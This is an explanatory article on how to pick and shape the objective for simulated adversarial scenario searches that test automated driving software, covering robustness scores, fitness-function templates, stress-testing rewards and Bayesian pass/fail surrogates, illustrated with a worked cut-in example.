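# Choosing the objective for adversarial scenario search in autonomous vehicle safety testing

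## What does a search for dangerous driving scenarios optimise?

An automated driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle without continuous human control. Developers test new versions in simulated traffic before using them on roads. In adversarial scenario search, an algorithm chooses where the other road users start, how fast they go and what they do, looking for combinations in which the driving software fails.

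The driving software is the *tested system*, and the car it drives is the *ego vehicle*. An *adversary* is a simulated road user that the search algorithm controls to provoke a failure. The initial conditions and the behaviour of the other road users define a *scenario*. Simulating it produces a *trace*, the record of all road users' positions, speeds and actions, and a stated rule turns the trace into a *verdict* of pass or fail. The *search objective* is the number the algorithm tries to raise or lower as it picks the next scenario. It can differ from the verdict, as when a search minimises the distance between two cars but the verdict depends on whether they touched, or on whether the tested system was to blame.

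### Why developers search

Ordinary driving produces failures too slowly to be a practical safety test. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites a RAND Corporation calculation that a fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers from 2017 to 2020, treats validation by mileage as plainly infeasible because a system may meet a virtually infinite number of situations.

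Crashes can be rare even in a simulator, and simulations take time. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) needed from tens of seconds to several minutes per scenario in simulators with detailed physics and sensors. Their experiments took more than 27,000 simulations and about 480 hours of computation. If one ordinary scenario in 10,000 ended in failure and each run took 30 seconds, random sampling would need about 83 hours of simulation per failure. Running simulations on parallel machines shortens the wait, but the machines cost money.

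*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes using a cost function to measure how safe each trace was, so that the search can favour less safe ones. The survey distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Most adversarial searches pursue the first. They deliberately produce failures more often than ordinary driving would, so their failure count is not a direct estimate of the crash rate.

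### A cut-in at 20 metres per second

One small scenario serves as the example throughout. The ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Another car moves into its lane g metres ahead and holds 12 m/s. The tested system reacts after 1.5 s and then brakes at 6 m/s².

The ego vehicle closes on the other car at 20 − 12 = 8 m/s. During the reaction time the gap shrinks by 8 × 1.5 = 12 m. Braking then has to remove the 8 m/s of closing speed, which uses up another 8²/(2 × 6) = 5.3 m. The ego vehicle therefore collides whenever

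g < 8 × 1.5 + 8²/(2 × 6) = 17.3 m.

| Gap at cut-in | Closest approach | Closing speed at impact | Verdict (no collision allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 22.7 m | none | pass |
| 20 m | 2.7 m | none | pass |
| 16 m | 0 m | 4 m/s | fail |
| 3 m | 0 m | 8 m/s | fail |

Real driving software has no such formula, and more than one parameter varies. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues tested the open-source system Autoware Mini on a cut-in with four parameters: the ego vehicle's target speed, the distance at which the other car starts to move over, the length of the manoeuvre and the speed difference. They counted a run as a failure when the time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed, fell below 0.5 s. Testing every combination of ten values per parameter would take 10,000 runs, or nearly 80 hours at their average of about 28 seconds per run. They gave their search two and a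 half hours, enough for about 320 runs in the detailed simulator.

### The loop

A developer first fixes the kind of scenario and a range for each parameter, such as a cut-in with g between 1 and 60 m. The algorithm then repeats four steps until the budget runs out.

1. It proposes one or more concrete scenarios, each with exact parameter values. The first batch usually comes from random draws or from a scheme that spreads them evenly over the ranges.
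2. The simulator runs each scenario with the tested system at the wheel of the ego vehicle.
3. A program reads the trace and computes the score. It also records the verdict.
4. The algorithm uses the scores to propose the next scenarios.

If the search objective is closest approach, three opening scenarios with gaps of 60, 40 and 20 m score 42.7, 22.7 and 2.7 m. The algorithm then proposes gaps around 20 m, and one at 16 m results in a crash. With the pass/fail verdict as the objective, all three opening scenarios score "pass", so the algorithm cannot rank them.

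Formal definitions separate the score from the verdict, though sometimes only slightly. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) defines a testing problem as a tuple (T, D, F, O): the system under test T, the domain D of possible scenarios, a fitness function F that maps a scenario to one or more numbers, and an oracle O that maps those numbers to pass or fail. Under this definition, the verdict can only use information contained in the score, so if F measures only distance, O cannot depend on who caused the crash. The SimFusion program computes the fitness and the verdict separately from the trace, so its verdict could depend on fault even if its score measured only distance.

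Both depend on the simulator, so its errors affect the score that the search optimises. In the 2025 paper, a lane-keeping system stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it on the same road in two others. In the SimFusion cut-in experiments, searches that used only a simplified simulator ran about 600 scenarios each and found no failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator.

### What each search method needs from the score

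**Random sampling** needs no score. It draws scenarios from fixed ranges or from a model of ordinary traffic, and needs only a pass or fail verdict on each to count failures. It is the baseline for judging other methods, which do not always outperform it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) reran a comparison in which a learning method had outperformed random testing of TransFuser, a neural driving model from 2021. They could reproduce the advantage only when the random baseline detected collisions from computed distances alone, while the learning method also used the simulator's collision sensors. When both used the sensors, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable, so the apparent advantage came from the difference in collision detection.

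**Genetic algorithms** keep a population of scenarios, recombine the parameters of good ones and perturb the results. Many use tournament selection, which draws two scenarios and keeps the better one. This method needs only a correct ranking, so a distance in metres works as well as its square. Ties are a problem because selection is random when every scenario scores the same. **Simulated annealing** perturbs one scenario at a time. It accepts any improvement, and it accepts a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/t), so the size of the difference matters as well as the ranking. The temperature t falls as the search proceeds. At t = 2 m, the algorithm accepts a change that widens the closest approach by 2 m about 37% of the time.

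**Bayesian optimisation** suits simulations that take a lot of computation. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The model gives an expected score and an uncertainty for every untried scenario, and a selection rule uses both to choose the next scenario to run. Since the usual model assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores, the method works best when the score changes gradually from one scenario to the next.

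Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, tested Bayesian optimisation on a motion planner with three scenario parameters. A full grid of 1,331 simulations contained two kinds of failure, in which the car left the road or the planner's solver could find no solution from the start. The search typically found its first example of each in fewer than 100 runs. When the model was fitted to the car's sideways displacement, the search moved toward fast approaches to slow cars, where the planner swerves most. It sampled across the whole range when the model was fitted instead to the solver's status code, which gives no information until a failure is found.

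The roaming was useful because displacement does not register solver failures. In a six-parameter version, one search on displacement alone needed 472 simulations to find a solver failure. Alternating between the two signals did better. The two signals measured different failures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a continuous score instead of a discrete one. It does show that a smooth score helps with the failure it measures and may do little for any other.

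**Reinforcement learning** produces a policy, a rule for choosing the adversary's next action at each time step based on the surrounding traffic. A single reward at the end of a run gives little information about which of the many actions mattered, so designers usually add a reward at each step, but this can steer learning away from the intended goal. In a second experiment, Giamattei and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. It received a small reward for closeness at every step and a very large one for a collision. On two of three routes, it caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. On the third, a left turn, it learned to bring the cars close together but caused fewer collisions than random testing.

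**Learned trajectory generators** start from models of recorded traffic. A diffusion model, for instance, refines random noise step by step into plausible trajectories, and an adversarial version also steers each step toward danger. The steering normally uses a gradient, so the objective must be differentiable with respect to the vehicles' motion, which a simple pass/fail result is not. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes one generator whose objective is to cause a collision with the ego vehicle while keeping the adversary's driving plausible and other road users safe. Another, AdvDiffuser, uses a learned model of collision reward to guide generation. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) gives computing time as the main limitation of the diffusion approach.

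**Language models** can propose a scenario without optimising a numerical score. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes LLMScenario, which prompts GPT-4 to build dangerous trajectories step by step from highway recordings. Later steps tend to reintroduce a score. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), a language model plays out the scenario, then guided diffusion regenerates the trajectories. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) has language models draft formal rules instead. For rules of this type, a program can compute robustness, the signed margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a rule.

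### Three jobs for a criterion

A criterion such as "minimum distance" or "the ego vehicle was at fault" can steer the search by supplying the number on which the next proposal is based, determine the verdict, or select which finished traces people will look at. Steering has to happen while the search runs. Selection can wait until the end, and so can the verdict if it isn't used for steering.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses different criteria to steer the search, decide which crashes count and organise them for inspection. It tests two highway controllers in a simple two-dimensional simulator. The adversary receives a reward for getting closer than a safe distance to the ego vehicle, plus a bonus of 30 points for a crash that counts. Temporal-logic rules exclude crashes in which the adversary cut in or braked at an unsafe distance, or accelerated into the ego vehicle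 from behind. The researchers group the remaining crashes by their sequence of events, which reduces about 200 distinct failures per controller to about 12 patterns, and then watch the videos.

The same rules determine whether a failure counts as valid and whether the search earns a bonus for finding it. With that bonus, reinforcement learning found more valid failures than a genetic algorithm, which found more than either random search or an older learning method that rewarded every crash equally. This is good evidence that a search finds more of what its objective rewards, but it doesn't show whether the rules identify the crashes that developers ought to fix.

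The cut-in shows why people disagree about what should guide the search. Both the 16 m and the 3 m cut-in end in a collision. A quicker reaction would have avoided the one at 16 m, but even an instant reaction would not have avoided the one at 3 m, because braking at 6 m/s² needs 5.3 m. Zhong and colleagues list "critical", "avoidable" and "responsible" as separate properties of a scenario, and found that the first has been studied far more than the others. An objective based on closest approach scores both crashes zero. If the objective also includes impact speed, as it does in some searches, the 3 m cut-in ranks higher.

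One response is to build fault into the objective, using a formal code of conduct such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) or a rerun with a reference driver, a model of a competent human. This steers the search away from the 3 m cut-ins. But fault is often judged only after a crash, and only as a yes or no, so most search methods get little guidance before then. The alternative is to guide the search by distance or TTC, which vary long before a collision, and to judge fault afterwards when sorting the traces. This has almost no drawback when g is the only parameter, but with four parameters and 320 runs, each run used on an unavoidable crash leaves one fewer for searching near 17 m.

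## How does a pass-fail rule become a score that a search can follow?

Until the search finds a failure, a pass-fail rule gives every scenario the same score, so most search methods do little more than sample at random. Simulated annealing, for instance, accepts every change, and Bayesian optimisation can only spread its runs across the scenario space.

The number of runs that random sampling needs to find a crash depends on how rare crashes are. In the cut-in, gaps below 17.3 m make up 28% of a range from 1 to 60 m, so random sampling would usually produce a crash within a few runs. If a crash required each of four parameters to lie in the worst tenth of its range, it would take 10,000 runs on average.

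Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, compared a pass-fail score with a graded one on a computer model of an automatic transmission. One rule required the engine to reach 2,000 rpm within 40 s, and the search varied throttle and brake to break it. When the score was 100 for a pass and −100 for a fail, simulated annealing never succeeded in 20 attempts of up to 1,000 simulations each. When the score was the margin between the highest engine speed and 2,000 rpm, it succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts.

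A model can learn such a score from past verdicts, but often a program can compute one directly from the rule.

### Signed margins

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as speeds and distances. Its rules are built from inequalities called predicates, such as "gap > 2 m". A predicate's signed margin is the amount by which it holds, here the gap minus 2 m. A gap of 5 m gives +3 m, and a gap of 1.5 m gives −0.5 m. A few operations combine these margins into a single score for the whole rule, called its robustness.

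| Rule | Robustness |
|---|---|
| f > c | f − c |
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A | the minimum of A over time |
| eventually A | the maximum of A over time |

*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) calls this definition the most common in testing and monitoring. It works because a minimum is positive only if every number in it is positive, just as "and" holds only if every part holds, and a maximum is positive if at least one number is, just as "or" holds if at least one part does. Positive robustness therefore means that the trace satisfies the rule, and negative robustness means that the trace violates it. Zero is inconclusive because, at a gap of exactly 2, "gap > 2" and "gap ≥ 2" both have a margin of zero, but only the second is satisfied.

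Take the rule that the gap must always stay above 2 m and that the ego vehicle must slow to below 13 m/s within 3 s:

always (gap > 2) and eventually, within 3 s, (speed < 13).

In the cut-in at g = 20 m, the ego vehicle continues at 20 m/s for 1.5 s and then brakes until it matches the other car's 12 m/s.

| Time | Gap | Gap − 2 | Ego speed | 13 − speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 18 | 20 m/s | −7 |
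| 1.5 s | 8 m | 6 | 20 m/s | −7 |
| 2 s | 4.75 m | 2.75 | 17 m/s | −4 |
| 2.5 s | 3 m | 1 | 14 m/s | −1 |
| 3 s | 2.67 m | 0.67 | 12 m/s | 1 |

The "always" part takes the smallest gap margin, 0.67, and the "eventually" part takes the largest speed margin, 1. The "and" takes the smaller of these, so the trace passes with a robustness of 0.67. At g = 19 m, every gap is 1 m shorter, so the robustness is −0.33 and the trace fails, although the cars never touch.

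*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) describes the size of the score as the radius of a neighbourhood in which every trace has the same verdict. For the 20 m cut-in, errors of less than 0.67 m in the gaps and 0.67 m/s in the speeds cannot turn the pass into a fail.

Robustness also changes gradually with the trace. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves this using the fact that minimum and maximum preserve Lipschitz continuity, a property that limits any change in the output to a fixed multiple of the change in the input. A slight change in the scenario can still make both the trace and the score jump, for instance if the tested system brakes for a gap of 20 m but swerves for one of 19 m. For trajectory generators that need gradients, *STLCG++* (2025)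 provides a differentiable form of STL.

### Ranking the crashes

If the rule is only that the cars must not touch, the ideal score for the cut-in is g − 17.3 m, where g is the gap. The score is positive for a pass and becomes more negative the further the gap falls below 17.3 m. The distance between the simulated cars gives this score as long as they don't touch. But a simulator that stops at impact records a distance of zero for every crash, so gaps of 17, 14 and 3 m all score zero.

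Impact speed restores a ranking. For gaps between 12 and 17.3 m, the ego vehicle hits the other car with a closing speed of

√(8² − 2 × 6 × (g − 12)),

which is 2 m/s at g = 17 m and about 6.3 m/s at g = 14 m. A search can use the closest approach as the score for a pass and minus the impact speed as the score for a crash. The result is still uneven. Below 12 m the cars collide before braking begins, so every crash happens at 8 m/s and the score is flat again. Just below 17.3 m it drops steeply, since a gap only 0.3 m too short already means an impact at 2 m/s. A Gaussian process that assumes gradual change will fit that drop poorly.

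Sometimes the most useful score is one near zero rather than the most negative one. Tuncali and colleagues designed their robustness so that large negative values meant high-speed collisions, then searched for values near zero, on the border between a crash and a near miss. They tested a simple camera-based controller on a street with parked cars and a jaywalking pedestrian, where crashes were easy to find but borderline cases were hard. Each search method had 20 trials of 200 simulations. One method started with 47 systematically varied scenarios and then applied simulated annealing to the absolute value of the robustness. On average, it came closer to zero than the two methods that relied on random sampling. In the cut-in, the same objective would lead the search to gaps near 17.3 m, where a slightly quicker reaction prevents the crash.

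### The adaptive stress testing reward

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure, usually with reinforcement learning, so its objective has to measure how ordinary the adversary's behaviour is. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk. The adversary chose the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The reward has three cases:

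- 0 when a failure occurs;
- −10,000 − 1,000 × d when the run ends without a failure, where d is the remaining distance in metres;
- −M at every other step, where M is the Mahalanobis distance of the adversary's action.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an action is. For a single quantity, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. The algorithm tries to maximise the total over the run.

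Suppose the adversary's only action in the cut-in is choosing the gap, and gaps in ordinary traffic average 40 m with a standard deviation of 10 m.

| Gap | Cost of the action | Reward at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0 | −32,667 | −32,667 |
| 20 m | 2.0 | −12,667 | −12,669 |
| 16 m | 2.4 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 3 m | 3.7 | 0 | −3.7 |

Among passes, the distance term dominates the score and leads the search toward shorter gaps. Crashes differ only in the action penalty, so the 16 m cut-in ranks above the 3 m one. A score based on impact speed would reverse that order. The total still shows whether a run passed or failed, because only crashes score above −10,000, and they all do unless their action penalties alone add up to 10,000.

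The formula as written uses the distance at the end of the run, not the closest approach. The two are equal in the cut-in, where the ego vehicle ends up following the other car at a constant gap, but they can differ a lot with a crossing pedestrian. If the car misses the pedestrian by half a metre and is 30 m down the road when the run ends, the final reward is −40,000. If the pedestrian merely stands 5 m from the car at the end, the reward is higher, at −15,000.

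The action penalties also track likelihood only roughly. For normally distributed actions, the log probability falls with the square of the Mahalanobis distance, while the penalty grows in proportion to the distance itself. A sequence with one action three standard deviations from the average and two average actions gets the same total penalty as three actions each one standard deviation away, but the first sequence is about 20 times less likely.

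This reward does not depend on who caused the crash. In most of the collisions that Corso and colleagues found with it, the car had behaved properly, so they made the reward depend on fault.

### Templates for fitness functions

Search-based software testing, which uses optimisation to generate test cases, calls the search objective a *fitness function*. Engineers used to invent one for each project. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2019), in *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposed reusable templates instead. The central one, which the search minimises, is

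min over time of (d(t) − safeDist(t)),

where d is the distance to another car and safeDist is the distance that a chosen safety model requires at that moment. Distance alone would mislead, because 5 m is ample in a traffic jam and far too little on a motorway. In STL terms, the template is the robustness of "always d > safeDist", and its sign gives the verdict.

If the safe distance in the cut-in is the distance the tested system needs to react and brake, it equals 1.5c + c²/12 at a closing speed of c, or 17.3 m at 8 m/s. During the reaction time, the gap shrinks by 12 m while the required distance stays the same. For an initial gap g, the template therefore gives g − 29.3 m, which is −9.3 at 20 m, −13.3 at 16 m and −15.3 at 14 m. These values fall steadily through the point at which crashes begin, so the search needs a separate term for impact speed only when g is below 12 m. However, the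 20 m cut-in now fails even though there is no contact.

Many scenarios in a wide parameter range never produce the situation that the developer wants to test. In the cut-in, the other car might change lanes behind the ego vehicle instead of ahead of it. Hauer and colleagues point out that a constant penalty for such cases makes the optimiser behave like random selection. Their templates grade the penalty by how far the scenario is from the right form, and then nest the conditions:

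- 10,000 if the other car does not change lanes;
- 1,000 plus the number of metres by which it is behind the ego vehicle, if it changes lanes behind;
- otherwise, the minimum of d − safeDist.

A lane change 30 m behind the ego vehicle scores 1,030 and one 5 m behind scores 1,005, so the search moves the other car forward. Any real cut-in scores far less. Each offset must exceed the largest value of the level below it, or a scenario of the wrong form could score better than one of the right form. The AST reward has the same structure with the sign reversed. The 10,000 term separates failures from passes, and the distance ranks the passes. A constant penalty is harmless if enough random scenarios already meet the condition, and Hauer and colleagues used one for that reason in their highway example.

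They wrote fitness functions of this kind for 24 types of highway crash and near-crash. This shows the templates are flexible, but the paper does not compare them with other objectives. Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner later adapted the templates to intersections in *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021).

Hauer and colleagues define a good test as one in which a correct system approaches the limits of safe behaviour and a faulty one crosses them. By that definition, the unavoidable crash at 3 m is a poor test, yet the template gives it the best possible score. A developer has to exclude such gaps from the parameter range or add another criterion. In *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen*, Hauer and Holzmüller (2019) note that a system that always keeps the largest possible distance would do best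 on this kind of score, though it might never change lanes in dense traffic. They suggest also searching for the largest gap that the system refuses to enter.

### When the score misleads

Taking the minimum keeps only the smallest value and discards the rest. In the worked STL example, the score of 0.67 comes from the gap. Another scenario with the same smallest gap but a speed margin of 0.7 instead of 1 is closer to breaking the rule, but it also scores 0.67. Researchers call this masking. It also happens over time, since a trace with two near misses of 1 m scores the same as a trace with one.

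The choice of units can decide which term does the masking. With the gap in centimetres, its margin in the example becomes 67, so the minimum switches to the speed margin and the same trace scores 1. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, discuss a rule that speed must exceed 20 km/h whenever the engine exceeds 4,000 rpm. "Whenever A, then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so the score at each moment is

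max(4,000 − rpm, speed − 20).

At 3,000 rpm and 30 km/h, the score is max(1,000, 10) = 1,000. Speed doesn't affect it until the engine is almost at 4,000 rpm. Switching from revolutions per minute to revolutions per hour makes the imbalance 60 times worse.

Dividing each margin by the range of its quantity puts the margins on a similar scale. This requires knowing the ranges, and it does not remove masking, because taking the minimum still keeps only one margin. Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the margins. Their algorithm works on one part of the rule at a time and treats the choice of part as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best. It tries both parts and increasingly favours the one whose margin is falling faster relative to its usual size. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to the results.

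Eddeland and colleagues used *valued Booleans*, which store the truth value and a non-negative margin separately. This leaves a developer free to change how margins combine without affecting the verdict. In the additive version, two true statements with margins x and y combine to

1 / (1/x + 1/y).

The margins of 0.67 and 1 from the example give 0.40. If the speed margin drops from 1 to 0.7, the result falls to 0.34, so the score now reflects the change. However, a long comfortable stretch can outweigh a brief dangerous one. Nine seconds with a margin of 3 m and one second at 1 m give 1/(9/3 + 1/1) = 0.25. Nine seconds at 10 m and one second at 0.4 m give 0.29, which counts as safer even though the smallest margin is much smaller.

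Eddeland and colleagues compared the minimum and the additive version with the verdict-only score of ±100. The table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded for some of their harder settings.

| Rule to break | Verdict only | Minimum | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine reaches 2,000 rpm within 40 s | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Engine speed stays under a limit in fourth gear, throttle between 45 and 50 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
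| No fourth gear early in the run | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| A newly selected gear stays engaged for a set time | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| Artificial system with a misleading margin | 20 | 3 | 3 |

The fourth-gear rule shows the plateau problem. The transmission is either in fourth gear or not, so the margin has only two possible values and gives the search no more information than the pass-fail verdict. The same thing happens when a simulator records only a yes-or-no flag for a quantity it could measure. For example, a "crossed the lane marking" flag doesn't change until the car crosses. The simplest fix is to record the distance to the marking, which changes as the car approaches it.

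When a rule has no underlying quantity to measure, the score can use time instead. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, extended STL with averaged operators. To the rule "no fourth gear in the first 4 s", they added "and preferably none until 10 s". The averaged part of the score is the share of the period from 4 to 10 s that passes before the gear engages. A shift at 9 s scores 5/6 and a shift at 6 s scores 2/6, although both simply pass under the original rule. The search can therefore move the shift gradually earlier, toward 4 s. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, up from none with the original rule. Averaging also raised the number of successes per 100 attempts from 32 to 81 for keeping the engine below 2,000 rpm for 40 s, and from 45 to 74 for keeping it between 3,500 and 4,500 rpm for 10 s.

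However, positive and negative margins can cancel in an average. A trace with a margin of +1 m for four seconds and −2 m for one second averages +0.4 m, even though it broke the rule. Akazaki and Hasuo therefore compute positive and negative robustness separately.

Some plateaus in the score come from the system rather than the rule. Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo give an example in *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) of a counter that resets to zero whenever an input falls outside a narrow band. If the last input is outside the band, none of the earlier ones affect the final score, so the score can't guide the search towards better ones. A crash that requires several manoeuvres in the right order could cause the same difficulty. To address this, they add rules for the intermediate steps and probabilities that link those steps to the final one.

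In the last row of the table, the search does worse with a score than without one. Eddeland and colleagues built a system that fails only when two inputs are both above 0.9, but whose margin shrinks as the inputs move toward zero. A search that reduces the margin therefore moves away from the failures, while the verdict-only search, which amounts to random sampling, found one every time. Real driving software may mislead a search in a similar way, for example if it handles very short gaps with an emergency brake but fails at moderate ones.

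These comparisons all used component models or artificial systems, so they do not show which score works best for a complete driving system. They still support Eddeland and colleagues' advice that every comparison include a baseline that uses only the pass-fail verdict.

### Turning the score back into a verdict

A threshold turns any score into a pass-fail result. For robustness, the threshold is zero by definition. For a safety metric, it is a choice, such as the 0.5 s time to collision (TTC) that Sorokin and colleagues used in the SimFusion experiments. If the gaps in the cut-in are spread evenly between 1 and 60 m, 28% of scenarios fail when failure means contact, 31% when it means coming within 2 m, and 36% when it means coming within 5 m. The tested system is the same in each case, so failure counts are comparable only if the thresholds match.

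A pass-fail threshold discards the ranking of scenarios on each side of it. With a limit of 2 m, closest approaches of 2.1 m and 20 m are both passes, and impacts at 4 and 8 m/s are both fails. The verdict also doesn't show how much simulation error would change it. A pass by 0.05 m may become a fail in a simulator with slightly different brakes, while a pass by 10 m probably will not. If developers store the score with each trace, they can apply a different threshold later without rerunning the simulations.

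A threshold of zero also requires a score whose sign shows whether the trace passed the rule. The sign of a weighted sum of margins doesn't reliably show this. For example, a gap margin of −0.3 and a speed margin of 1 average 0.35, which looks like a pass although the trace broke the gap rule. Valued Booleans avoid this error by storing the truth value separately, and AST avoids it by checking for a failure directly.

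Hauer and colleagues also use the sign of the score to judge a whole type of scenario. If even the worst scenario keeps the safe distance, they consider the system safe for that type. This conclusion is valid only if the search has found the true worst case, which a heuristic search cannot guarantee. A single trace with a negative score is enough to show that the system broke the rule in that simulation, whether or not it is the worst case.

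## Can a search work when each simulation returns only pass or fail?

A search can work with only pass-or-fail results once it has at least one of each to learn from. A statistical model fitted to those results predicts how likely failure is in untested scenarios, and the search uses that prediction as its score. This is useful when there is no measure of how close a run came to the opposite result, as with a reviewer's judgement or a yes-or-no ruling that the tested system was to blame.

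The most fully developed example comes from aviation. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fitted a Gaussian process to pass/fail results, used it to choose three new tests, ran them, and refitted the process.

### From verdicts to probabilities

A Gaussian process predicts numbers of any size, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The logit function, ln(p/(1 − p)), converts a probability into a number of any size. At exactly 0 or 1 it is infinite, so the method first moves each verdict slightly inward, by a small constant ε. Each verdict then becomes

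z = ln(φ/(1 − φ))/s, where φ = 1 − ε for a fail and φ = ε for a pass.

The constant s sets how steep the curve between pass and fail is. With ε = 0.01 and s = 1, a fail becomes +4.6 and a pass becomes −4.6. The Gaussian process interpolates between these values and gives a prediction ẑ and an uncertainty σ for every other scenario. The logistic function reverses the logit, and a small correction undoes the shift by ε:

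p̂ = (1/(1 + exp(−sẑ)) − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

A prediction of ẑ = 0 gives a failure probability p̂ of 0.5. Far from any tested scenario, ẑ returns to zero, so a p̂ of 0.5 can mean either that the scenario is on the boundary between pass and fail or that no similar scenario has been tested.

### Three rules for the next test

Each round runs one test from each rule:

1. Explore: run the scenario with the largest σ.
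2. Refine the boundary: run the scenario with the largest p̂(1 − p̂) + λσ. The first term peaks where p̂ = 0.5. Moss and colleagues set λ to 0.1.
3. Sample the predicted failure region: draw a random scenario from those where p̂ + λσ is at least 0.5.

All three rules also favour scenarios that are common in operation. In the first two, this preference weakens over the rounds, so the search eventually covers rare scenarios too.

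Suppose the cut-in has produced a pass at a gap of 30 m and a fail at 10 m, and that all gaps from 1 to 60 m are equally common. Let the correlation between two gaps fall with their distance d as exp(−d/20), with d in metres, and let σ be 1 far from any data. The two verdicts then give these predictions:

| Gap | Predicted failure probability | Uncertainty σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 96% | 0.77 |
| 10 m | 100% | 0 |
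| 15 m | 91% | 0.59 |
| 20 m | 50% | 0.68 |
| 30 m | 0% | 0 |
| 45 m | 9% | 0.88 |
| 60 m | 26% | 0.97 |

The first rule picks 60 m and the second picks 20 m. The third draws a gap below about 20.6 m, say 14 m. The first two gaps pass and the third fails. In the next round, the first rule picks 45 m, in the middle of the widest untested stretch, and the second picks 17 m, halfway between the nearest pass and fail. The third might draw 6 m. The 45 m gap passes and the other two fail, so six new simulations have narrowed the boundary to between 17 and 20 m. Its true position is 17.3 m.

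Bisection does better here. It always tests the midpoint between the nearest pass and fail, so it tries 20 m, then 15 m, then 17.5 m, and so on. After six simulations, the boundary is known to lie between 17.2 and 17.5 m.

But bisection assumes that there is only one boundary. If a tracking fault also made the tested system crash at gaps between 43 and 47 m, bisection would miss those crashes, while the exploration rule would find them with its test at 45 m. Bisection also works along only one line at a time, varying one parameter while the others stay fixed. With four parameters, trying ten values for each of the three fixed ones gives 1,000 lines, and six simulations per line brings the total to 6,000. The time limit in the SimFusion cut-in experiments allowed about 320 runs of the detailed simulator.

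### What the learned score means

The score p̂ is the predicted chance that a scenario ends in failure. It doesn't measure the severity of a failure or the margin in a single run, because the pass/fail results used to estimate it record neither. With enough data, it approaches 1 for both the 17 m and 10 m cut-ins.

In a simulator that always gives the same result for the same scenario, intermediate values only reflect a lack of data. The table's model would predict a 71% chance of failure at 18 m, where the ego vehicle never crashes. More tests nearby would bring that down to zero. If repeated runs of the same scenario can end differently, an intermediate value can also describe the system. However, the Gaussian process formulas in Moss and colleagues' paper have no noise term, so the prediction at a tested scenario equals the result observed there. Gaussian process classification, a related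 method, treats each result as a random draw from an underlying probability, but its model can only be computed approximately.

A surrogate fitted to a continuous score needs less data than one fitted to pass or fail results, because each run provides more information. Passes at 40 and 30 m have closest approaches of 22.7 and 12.7 m, and a straight line through them reaches zero at 17.3 m, which gives an estimate of where crashes begin before any run has crashed. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) fits surrogates to robustness values in this way and puts an interval around each prediction. If the interval for a region contains zero, the method leaves the region undecided and splits it into smaller ones.

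### How well the method worked

Moss and colleagues first tested their selection method on three artificial problems with two parameters each, where they knew the true failure regions. One problem had a single curved region, one had two separate squares and one had three smooth regions. They compared their method with random sampling and three schemes that spread tests evenly. They gave every method 999 evaluations and fitted the same kind of Gaussian process to the results.

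| Problem | Error in failure probability, three rules | Error, other schemes | Verdicts predicted correctly, three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region | 0.7% | 26–58% | 99.98% |
| Two squares | 0.7% | 17–27% | 100% |
| Three regions | 0.1% | 0.3–10% | 99.84% |

The other schemes also predicted about 99% of pass/fail results correctly, yet some of their failure probabilities were off by half. Misclassifying 1% of scenarios can cause a large error in the failure probability if those scenarios are likely to occur. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) also describes how a surrogate's errors near the pass/fail boundary carry over into estimates computed from it.

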